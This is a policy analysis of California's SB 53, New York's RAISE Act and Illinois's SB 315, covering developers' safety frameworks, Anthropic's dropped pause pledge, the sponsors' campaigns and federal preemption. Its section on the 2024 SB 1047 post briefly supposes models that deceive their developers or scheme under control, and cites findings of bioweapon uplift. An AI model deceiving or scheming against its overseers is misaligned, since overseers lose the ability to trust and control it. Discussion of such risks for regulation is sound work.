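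OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. The introduction says the framework is meant to satisfy California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also presents it as the framework that California's act requires the company to publish, so Mondaq's description of it as a voluntary structure designed for all three states is not quite right. Because the three state acts share a template, the same text would probably meet most of the requirements in New York and Illinois.

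The statute has clearly influenced the wording of OpenAI's framework. For example, the definition of loss of control repeats the act's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. OpenAI also makes a fairly substantial promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. SB 53 makes this promise binding, but a breach would be hard to prove because OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and judges "holistically" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

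Both companies kept a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. A company can therefore put modest promises in the document that the state can enforce and more ambitious ones in its voluntary policy.

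### Whether the frameworks improved after January 2026

Most large developers had safety policies before any state required them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with published policies. Each policy already covered how the company would update it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates the practice to 2023.

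The companies also influenced the legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with two international agreements and a model framework that Anthropic had written for legislators. It finds that bills close to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. So the state laws largely codify norms that the leading companies had already set.

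The laws could still have raised the standard, especially at companies that had done less. The best available comparison comes from the *AI Safety Index*, for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the grades for safety frameworks beside Zhu's count of changes in each company's main 2026 revision.

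| Company | Grade, November 2025 | Grade, June 2026 | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No revision traced | | |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | D+ | D | 24 | 10 | 10 |

No company's grade moved by more than one step, and two members left the panel and one joined between the two editions. Alibaba Cloud also rose one step, from F to D-, without publishing a framework, so a one-step change evidently means little.

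If the laws were raising standards at the companies that had done least, Meta and xAI should have improved. Meta did, adding 57 commitments, far more than any other company. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. But its reviewers also noticed a change of attitude at Meta after a change of leadership, so the Californian law is only one possible cause of the improvement.

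xAI went the other way. Its revision of June 2026 weakened more commitments than it strengthened or added, and Zhu found no published account of the changes. If the revised document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the act required the company to publish a justification for any material change. The institute's reviewers, who may have graded the earlier version, called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company had defined authority to act on them.

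Zhu's counts show that the frameworks grew after January 2026, while companies continued to loosen many existing commitments. In the six revisions before that date, 78 percent of the existing commitments that changed materially were weakened, removed or moved to another document. In the six revisions after it, the share was 72 percent. These percentages exclude new commitments, which add up to 52 in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones (64 without Meta's).

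The companies did not explain these changes any better after the law took effect. Their own accounts failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes before the law and 67 percent afterwards. That comparison rests on only eight revisions, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it. Anthropic's Claude models helped with much of the coding, and no person apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. A count also gives a promise to stop training a dangerous model the same weight as a promise to update a web page.

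### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic did more than most developers to establish the practice that SB 53 made compulsory. It has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and it endorsed the bill before it passed (Anthropic, 2025). On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy.

The first version of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Version 2.0 had already softened this commitment in 2024. If the company could not put certain safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account of the revision.

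Version 3.0 removed the remaining commitments to pause unilaterally, along with a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances. It also separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described this as a move from a commitment to pause to mere "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

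Anthropic defended the change at length. In the passage Zhu quotes, the company says it was openly acknowledging the difficulties before its models reached the higher capability levels. It wanted its unilateral commitments to be "more realistic", meaning difficult but still achievable. Anthropic seems to reason that a smaller promise it can keep alone is worth more than a larger one it might have to break. The condition about competitors fits this reasoning, because one developer's pause achieves little if less careful developers carry on.

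By June 2026, according to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of pausing, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, paused at the same time on verifiable terms. Critics reply that no company will pause if each waits for the others. The institute's reviewers argue that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause.

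SB 53 permits all this. The pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had described in December as its voluntary policy, separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for the state. Even if a court treated the voluntary policy as part of the legal framework, the act lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, and Anthropic published its reasons along with the change. The act's ban on misleading statements doesn't prohibit the change either, since a company that openly withdraws a promise has not misled anyone about it.

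The norm in SB 53 is that companies publish their policies and explain their changes. It never included pausing, and Anthropic explained in public why it was giving up the pledge, so a defender of the norm view could say that the episode shows the law working. But Anthropic explained the rest of the revision less fully. Although its account ran to about 14,000 words, Zhu found that it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes, and did not mention 27 of those 58 even in general terms.

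One of the 27 was a commitment on security audits. The old policy promised plans for independent validation of the company's threat models, audits of a sample of its security controls, and regular testing by renowned outside experts. The nearest equivalent Zhu found is the compliance framework's statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can enforce the new document, but the commitment in it is much vaguer. One case proves little, but critics did predict that commitments would become vaguer once lawyers had to defend every promise.

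### What would show that the laws created a norm

As long as every company complies, it is hard to tell whether a law created a norm or recorded an existing one. The difference should appear among companies that the law does not bind. If developers below the revenue threshold, or outside the three states' reach, begin to publish frameworks because their customers and staff now expect it, the laws have set a norm. There is little sign of this so far. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, though the laws may cover some of them.

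Researchers could also compare the practices that legislators wrote into law with those they left out. In the first half of 2026, the leading developers kept publishing frameworks, which California required, and weakened their pledges to pause, which no state required. One would expect this if the law were sustaining the norm. But publishing a document is far easier than stopping work on a model, so the companies might well have done the same without any law.

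New duties are a clearer test because the industry was not already performing them. California's confidential summaries on internal use are probably the best example, but outsiders cannot see whether companies send them or prepare them carefully. Illinois's audits will be easier to observe. Independent checks are still rare, and the institute's reviewers found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently checked. If developers not covered by Illinois's law start to hire auditors after 2028, legislators will have created a new industry practice.

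## The view that the laws prepare the way for stronger ones

Some supporters would not mind if SB 53 changed little in its first few years, because they value it mainly as a start. *What is SB 1047 for?*, a 2024 post by the person who wrote the reply to the LessWrong question, made this case for SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI the year before, had asked supporters how, step by step, the bill would make the world safer. The post answered that the bill was not enough on its own, but was one "piece of the regulatory machine" that its writer hoped to see built.

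Most of the machine did not exist yet. It depends on evals, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. One kind would show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help to invent a biological weapon or deceive its developer. The writer thought these tests were laborious to build but feasible. A much harder kind would show that a model with such abilities is safe anyway, either because researchers can prove how it will choose to act or because the developer can control it even if it is scheming. These would need scientific breakthroughs. The plan then runs roughly as follows:

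1. The law makes the developers of the largest models write safety plans and test for dangerous abilities.
2. For a while the tests find nothing alarming, and development continues.
3. A test finds that a new model is dangerous, and officials ask the company how it knows that the model is safe to build or release.
4. The company offers a plan, which is probably poor, and expert officials explain to the attorney general what is wrong with it.
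5. The state holds up development until the company has a plan that makes sense to officials.
6. Outside researchers invent the harder tests, and legislators write them into law.

The writer thought that amendments to SB 1047 had weakened the fifth step, which would now need "additional political work". The writer still expected the bill to act as a "tripwire", forcing the government to pay attention at an important moment.

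SB 53 fits this plan poorly because it gives no official the job described in the fourth step. The third step, however, may already have begun. Shaw Local reported that in May 2026 Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Illinois legislators that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Nobody in California had a duty to ask those companies whether their safeguards were good enough. The findings did reach politicians, but as testimony for another state's bill, and the leading companies had been publishing such evaluations before any state required it.

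Readers of the 2024 post disagreed about when an early law would matter most. One expected it to help after a limited catastrophe, such as a terrorist attack involving AI, because the state could then hold companies liable and tighten the rules. Another replied that a serious disaster would lead to regulation anyway, so an early law makes more difference if there is no warning or only a faint one. The second argument seems stronger if the law creates an office that can notice trouble, since a law that only defines terms would do little until some event made legislators return to it.

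### Four things a first law can leave behind

Legislators have reused the definitions most widely. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, Newsom objected to the focus on the largest and most expensive models, warning that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53 with the same computing threshold, which New York and Illinois then adopted. Legislators can now impose new duties on "large frontier developers", as Illinois did with audits, without reopening the argument about whom to regulate.

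This works only while the definition still covers the dangerous models. The committee warned that as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophe. The California expert report therefore advised policymakers to make it possible to change what the definition measures, as well as the numbers. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network had the opposite worry, telling Illinois legislators that $500 million in revenue would soon be "not that much money" in AI, so the law would reach companies they had not meant to cover. Correcting either problem in California requires a new vote.

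An office with expertise could make such corrections itself, and supporters of SB 1047 hoped for one. Early drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications and publish its findings, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the official digests. Wiener removed the division in August 2024. The final bill kept a Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the state's yearly regulations on which models the bill covered. SB 53 has neither body, and legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust its scope. New York's new office, which can write rules, is much closer to what the theory requires. It would need staff who can read a long safety plan full of what one commenter on the 2024 post called "corporate niceties" and work out what is missing.

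Opponents of SB 1047 feared the same mechanism. *Guide to SB 1047*, another LessWrong post, reports warnings from people including the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball that regulators, once they exist, look for more things to regulate. A commenter on the guide could not see how the amended bill would stop California from using the law to regulate matters unrelated to existential risk. If Cowen and Ball are right about how regulators behave, that is a reason to expect the current laws to lead to stronger ones, whether or not one likes the result. A commenter on the 2024 post, who expected any such bureaucracy to become corrupt in the long run, suggested that the law expire by about 2048.

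In his veto message, Newsom objected that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Giving legislators more information would answer that objection. The expert report used the history of tobacco companies to argue that AI developers should be open about their own research on risk. If developers must disclose their assessments and report incidents, later bills can be based on a record of what has gone wrong. So far, such records have contributed very little to legislation. California's first yearly reports are not due until January 2027, after New York and Illinois had finished legislating. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, the report will contain little once officials have removed details that could identify a company.

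Finally, the laws lay political groundwork by building a coalition and proving that a bill of this type can become law. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, as did the bill's sponsors, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. By May 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were testifying for the Illinois bill, and requests from Senate Republicans and others had shaped its amendments.

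That is a large change in two years, but it will lead to stronger laws only if the coalition's members also support bills that burden them. A company that supports a law because it already does most of what the law requires has given no sign that it would support a ban on releasing its next model.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final version would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to write a safety protocol before starting to train it. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model.

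If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for later offences. For a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold, the maximum penalty for a first offence would be about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

The bill passed easily. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that it passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August, and that the Senate then approved the amended text 30 to 9. Other published counts of the last two votes differ slightly. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. An override would have needed two thirds of each house. In the 80-member Assembly that is 54 votes, about six more than the bill had received.

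In the veto message, Newsom promised that California would not abandon its responsibility, and he asked a group of experts for a report. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised SB 1047 in print, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which developers to regulate. Wiener's next bill included only some of the recommendations.

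LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the votes on SB 53, which are easy to misread. The Senate passed the bill by 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, before the expert report came out and the amendments that followed it. The final text passed by 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, and it received eleven more votes in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate.

The legislature had already shown with SB 1047 that it would pass a strong bill, so the new evidence from SB 53 was that this governor would sign a weak one.

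New York's experience fits poorly with the view that these laws prepare the way for stronger ones. Its legislature passed the original RAISE bill, which banned unsafe releases and required audits, a few months before Newsom signed SB 53. SB 53 then gave New York's governor a milder text to borrow from, which helped to remove both provisions. Without California's example, the governor might have vetoed RAISE, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so New York may still have ended up with more regulation than it would have had otherwise.

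Illinois built on the Californian text. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the House vote as unanimous, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor* puts it at 110 to 0. Most of the argument was about the audits. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then specified who may conduct the audits and what they must cover, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

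| Bill | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Independent audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Yes | Yearly, from 2026 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, before its final amendments | No | From 2030 | Narrowed by September 2025 |
| SB 53, as enacted | No | No | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE, as first passed | Yes | Yes | Signed, December 2025, on terms that required amendment |
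| RAISE, as amended | No | No | Law since March 2026 |
| SB 315 | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Signed, July 2026 |

After SB 1047, legislators passed weaker bills and then restored some of what had been dropped, though less than the table suggests. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer met duties the legislature had written, including the duty to take reasonable measures against critical harm, while the auditors in Illinois will mainly check whether a developer follows a framework it wrote for itself. No enacted law has brought back the ban on release, the shutdown requirement or the checks on buyers of computing power.

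States had no frontier AI safety laws in force in 2024 and now have three, and the later ones mostly added duties. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports and gave an office power to write rules, and Illinois added audits less than two years after the veto. Supporters of the groundwork view can fairly say that a vetoed bill protects nobody. But their theory also predicts that a state will return to its own law and strengthen it, and there has been little of that so far. California's SB 813, on third-party assessments, probably comes closest.

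### The laws as credentials for Wiener and Bores

In the political version of the theory, the content of the laws matters less than their sponsors' careers. If legislators who take on AI companies win higher office, others will copy them. Both sponsors ran for Congress in 2026, so this version has had a rough test.

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, set out to defeat him. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the group's spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

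Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 35 percent to 39 percent with most of the votes counted. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million to support him. Over $13 million of that came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Anthropic indirectly funds. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor, and $2.5 million came from a group whose backers include AI workers. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

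It is hard to learn much about AI from this result. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent. Transformer notes that Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the eve of the vote, perhaps because the attacks made him famous. Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 percent. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies that had shown interest in the seat.

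Leading the Future also seems to have wanted to make an example of Bores. Transformer compares the campaign with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to others. The best early evidence on whether such a warning works comes from Illinois, where SB 315 passed almost without opposition about six months into the campaign against Bores. The campaign evidently did not frighten legislators there, but OpenAI's support made SB 315 a safe vote. A bill that the whole industry opposed would be a better test.

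Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who had opposed SB 1047 and endorsed his rival Connie Chan. He had a double-digit lead in early results from the June primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). In November he led Chan 55 percent to 44 with a little over half the votes counted, as KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported, and she conceded.

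AI was probably a small part of Wiener's appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) summarized his record with examples from housing and transgender rights. His victory statement mentioned AI once, in a list that also included health care, transit and clean energy. The safest conclusion from his win is that a politician can write an AI safety law and still be elected.

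This version of the theory also has a built-in weakness. If a law's main use is to give its sponsor something to campaign on, its content hardly matters. The sponsor then has a reason to accept almost any amendment that lets the bill pass under the same name. RAISE lost its ban on unsafe releases but was still central to a campaign on which AI safety groups spent $19 million.

### When weak first laws grow

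Opponents of starting small argue that a weak law can use up the political will for a strong one, because a legislator who has voted for "AI safety" can tell voters that the problem is being dealt with. Crowell & Moring already describe the three acts as "essentially a national framework". Jon Iwry worries that low standards could become permanent, but he also says the laws could act as a "springboard" towards stronger regulation. Both outcomes have happened with older laws.

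California's rules on car exhaust are the classic success, and they began much like the plan in the 2024 post. In 1960 the state created a board to test devices that reduce pollution from cars. New cars would have to carry exhaust controls only after the board approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers said they needed more time. But after the board approved four devices from other manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers fitted their own controls to their 1966 models.

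The legislature later merged the board into the Air Resources Board, which has tightened the limits many times. In 1967 Congress stopped other states from setting their own standards for new cars but allowed California to seek a waiver. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's rules.

In that case, outsiders invented the technology and the existing law then required its use. The AI laws have no such provision. If researchers found a reliable test of whether a model is safe, no developer would have to use it until a legislature or New York's office acted. Exhaust was also easier to regulate, since engineers could measure it and people in Los Angeles could see the smog.

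Privacy law is a closer match to SB 53. California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 required websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, but the act set almost no limits on what the policy could allow. Fifteen years passed before the legislature gave consumers broad rights to see their data, delete it and refuse its sale. Legislators acted largely because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a tougher measure on the ballot, and he agreed to withdraw it if they passed a law. In 2020 voters strengthened that law and created an agency to enforce it.

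The disclosure law plainly did not prevent the later one, but it is much less clear that it helped, since the pressure for the later law came from a rich campaigner and a public angry about data scandals. A weak template can also spread. After Virginia passed a milder privacy law in 2021, most of the states that followed used its model instead of California's.

These two histories are well known partly because the laws grew stronger, which not all laws do. Federal regulators managed to restrict only a handful of existing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, yet Congress did not overhaul it until 2016.

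The biggest problem with applying the more successful precedents to AI is how long they took. Wisor told Illinois legislators that model capabilities double every four months. Even if that estimate is loose, fifteen years between a disclosure law and a substantive one would be far too long, and the six years California took to get from its pollution board to exhaust controls on new cars might also be too long. A first law is therefore more useful if an office can tighten it without another political fight. New York's office will have some of that power from January 2027. In California, the legislature would have to vote again, and Wiener will be in Washington by then, where Congress could turn a modest state law into a limit on what other states can require.

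## The view that states should not regulate frontier AI, and the federal attempts to stop them

Opponents of the state laws think states should stay out because rules made in California, New York and Illinois may spread to the other 47 states. They argue that if one legislature's rules are going to apply to the whole country, that legislature should be Congress. The Trump administration takes this position, as do trade associations such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the startup coalition American Innovators Network, and venture investors including Marc Andreessen. Supporters who expect the state laws to set norms welcome the prospect of the rules spreading.

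### The case for leaving frontier AI to Congress

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues against state regulation mainly because it can create conflicting rules. Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that Schruers gave an example at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. He pointed to online safety laws that require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. In his view, smaller businesses would bear the heaviest costs, and some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

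President Trump made the argument more bluntly when he signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. He said that if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states, "you could forget it", because one hostile state could stop them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

Opponents can also point out that biological weapons and large cyberattacks are national security problems, on which the federal government has the intelligence and most of the experts. Some of the best support for this comes from Bullock (2026), who approves of the state laws but argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal government has orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity than any state and is the only body that can realistically run complex security projects. The federal government has also made the most drastic decision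 so far about a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

Critics also complain that Illinois's audits are subjective. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has few settled standards, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Another objection is democratic, since a Texan who dislikes how Illinois regulates AI cannot vote against the legislators responsible.

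### How far the three laws conflict

The Californian, New York and Illinois acts do not seem to conflict in the strict sense, because a developer can obey all three. Bullock calls their transparency provisions substantially identical, and where deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. It does have to duplicate some work, such as reporting incidents to three states and registering in two. This costs money, but most of the cost falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. None of the three states requires the kind of approval Trump described.

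The larger numbers in this debate cover state AI laws in general. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. When he published the count in November 2025, SB 53 was the only frontier safety law in force or awaiting its start date. He also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Because it isn't specific to frontier safety laws, it is very weak evidence of what SB 53 costs. Schruers's example of age verification also comes from a different area of law.

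The worry about a future patchwork is more reasonable. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, partly defends SB 53 because the act is narrow. It prefers disclosure to technical requirements or approvals before release, since disclosure leaves companies room to experiment, and it likes the act's use of existing national and international standards. But it worries that five or ten more states will adopt their own definitions. It cited New York and Michigan as states that were diverging, but New York has since dropped its separate cost thresholds and copied California's. CSIS says Michigan's bill, which covers companies based on their spending, is not close to passing. States have mostly copied one another so far, but no state is required to.

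Utah's experience suggests that the administration has concerns beyond consistency. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's HB 286 had the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and 15-day reporting limit as California's SB 53, although it also required child protection plans for some chatbots. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. A bill this close to California's should have been fairly easy to fix if fragmentation were the only problem.

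### Who bears the costs

A startup that builds a product on another company's model has no duties under the three acts. One that trains its own frontier model has only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty, until its revenue passes $500 million. Large developers might raise the prices they charge startups to cover compliance, but their compliance costs are small.

Congress may be stricter with startups than the states have been. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, which would treat a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in computing expenses would avoid the heavier state duties but not the federal ones. Investors who want a national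 law to protect young companies might regret replacing the state laws with this one.

Companies can partly address the complaint about audits themselves by writing precise commitments in their frameworks, which leaves Illinois's auditors less to interpret.

Several supporters of state laws accept much of the opponents' premise about national security. Fiefia, for example, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But that premise is a better reason to pass a federal law than to remove the state laws first. State disclosure duties did not prevent the order against Fable 5. They also did not prevent the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation from agreeing with five developers to test models before release, as CSIS reports. A stronger argument for opponents might be that three state offices holding confidential summaries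 of dangerous capabilities give foreign spies three more targets.

The democratic objection is partly fair, but these laws impose very little on Texans, who can read the published frameworks for free. The objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, whose ban on unsafe releases could have kept a model out of Texas too. Texans are also represented in Congress, which can override state laws at any time.

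### What the President can do without Congress

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also displace state law expressly, by naming what states may not do, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that no room is left for them. An executive order mainly gives instructions to federal officials. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore has to work through a longer route, which Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes:

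1. The Department of Commerce reviews state AI laws and refers those it finds too burdensome to the Justice Department.
2. A special task force there decides which ones to challenge.
3. A court decides whether the law is valid.

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. A developer's duties under those laws stay the same until a court rules. A separate task force, which the department created in November, coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI, as Dille reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

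The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme called BEAD, namely the funds left for purposes other than building networks. This threat may persuade a state to repeal a law, but it does not itself repeal any. A state that lost money could also sue, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on a grant clearly, and a president cannot simply add new ones. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would sue if Colorado lost money. He told MS NOW, in *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*, that without Congress the President has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them.

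Federal agencies can sometimes override state law by regulation, if Congress has given them the power. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on something weaker, a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC lacks this authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Policy statements also do not bind courts, and there is hardly any federal regulation of frontier model safety for SB 53 to conflict with.

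### What a lawsuit would have to show

According to a Justice Department memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force will challenge state laws on the grounds that existing federal regulations override them, that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or that they are otherwise illegal. Companies can also challenge the laws under the First Amendment, which protects them from some kinds of compelled speech.

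The commerce argument rests on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it that a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, or impose a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefit. SB 53 would be hard to challenge on these grounds because it treats developers alike wherever they are based, and many of those it covers are Californian. A challenger claiming an excessive burden would also have to explain why publishing these documents is so costly when leading companies were already publishing similar ones voluntarily. Illinois's audits would be easier to challenge because they add a real expense.

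A challenger could instead argue that California is regulating conduct in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The justices refused to treat a state law as almost automatically unconstitutional because it has such effects.

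The First Amendment is probably the greater danger to these laws. Courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are much stricter when a state makes businesses express opinions. A challenger would have to show that publishing a frontier AI framework counts as expressing opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 similarly makes a company explain its policies on a disputed subject. California could answer that safeguards and test results are facts about a product, like crash test results, and that the company chooses its own thresholds. A ruling against the framework duty would remove the main requirement of all three laws, though the ban on misleading statements would probably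 survive.

Nobody appears to have sued over the three frontier acts by early December 2026, but the administration has supported lawsuits against other state AI laws. On 9 April, xAI challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination under the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause. Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to intervene, arguing that the law violated equal protection (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). In August, the department backed another xAI suit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

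Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement for the original law on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuit. The lawsuit was not the only pressure on the original law, since the state had already postponed it once. Still, a lawsuit can evidently help weaken a law without a court ruling.

### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can reliably displace the state laws, and its proposals have become narrower with each attempt.

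| Date | Proposal or action | Effect on state AI laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Would have blocked laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None directly | In effect |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | None unless Congress adopts it | Published as a recommendation |
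| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Would have blocked laws "specifically regulating" model development for three years | Partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced, under revision |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revised summary of the FRONTIER Act | Would displace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones | Full text not released |

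The White House framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The June 2026 draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed more regulation than that, including third-party audits, and Bullock points out that it took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The House Democrats' AI commission still opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers soon wrote against its preemption clause.

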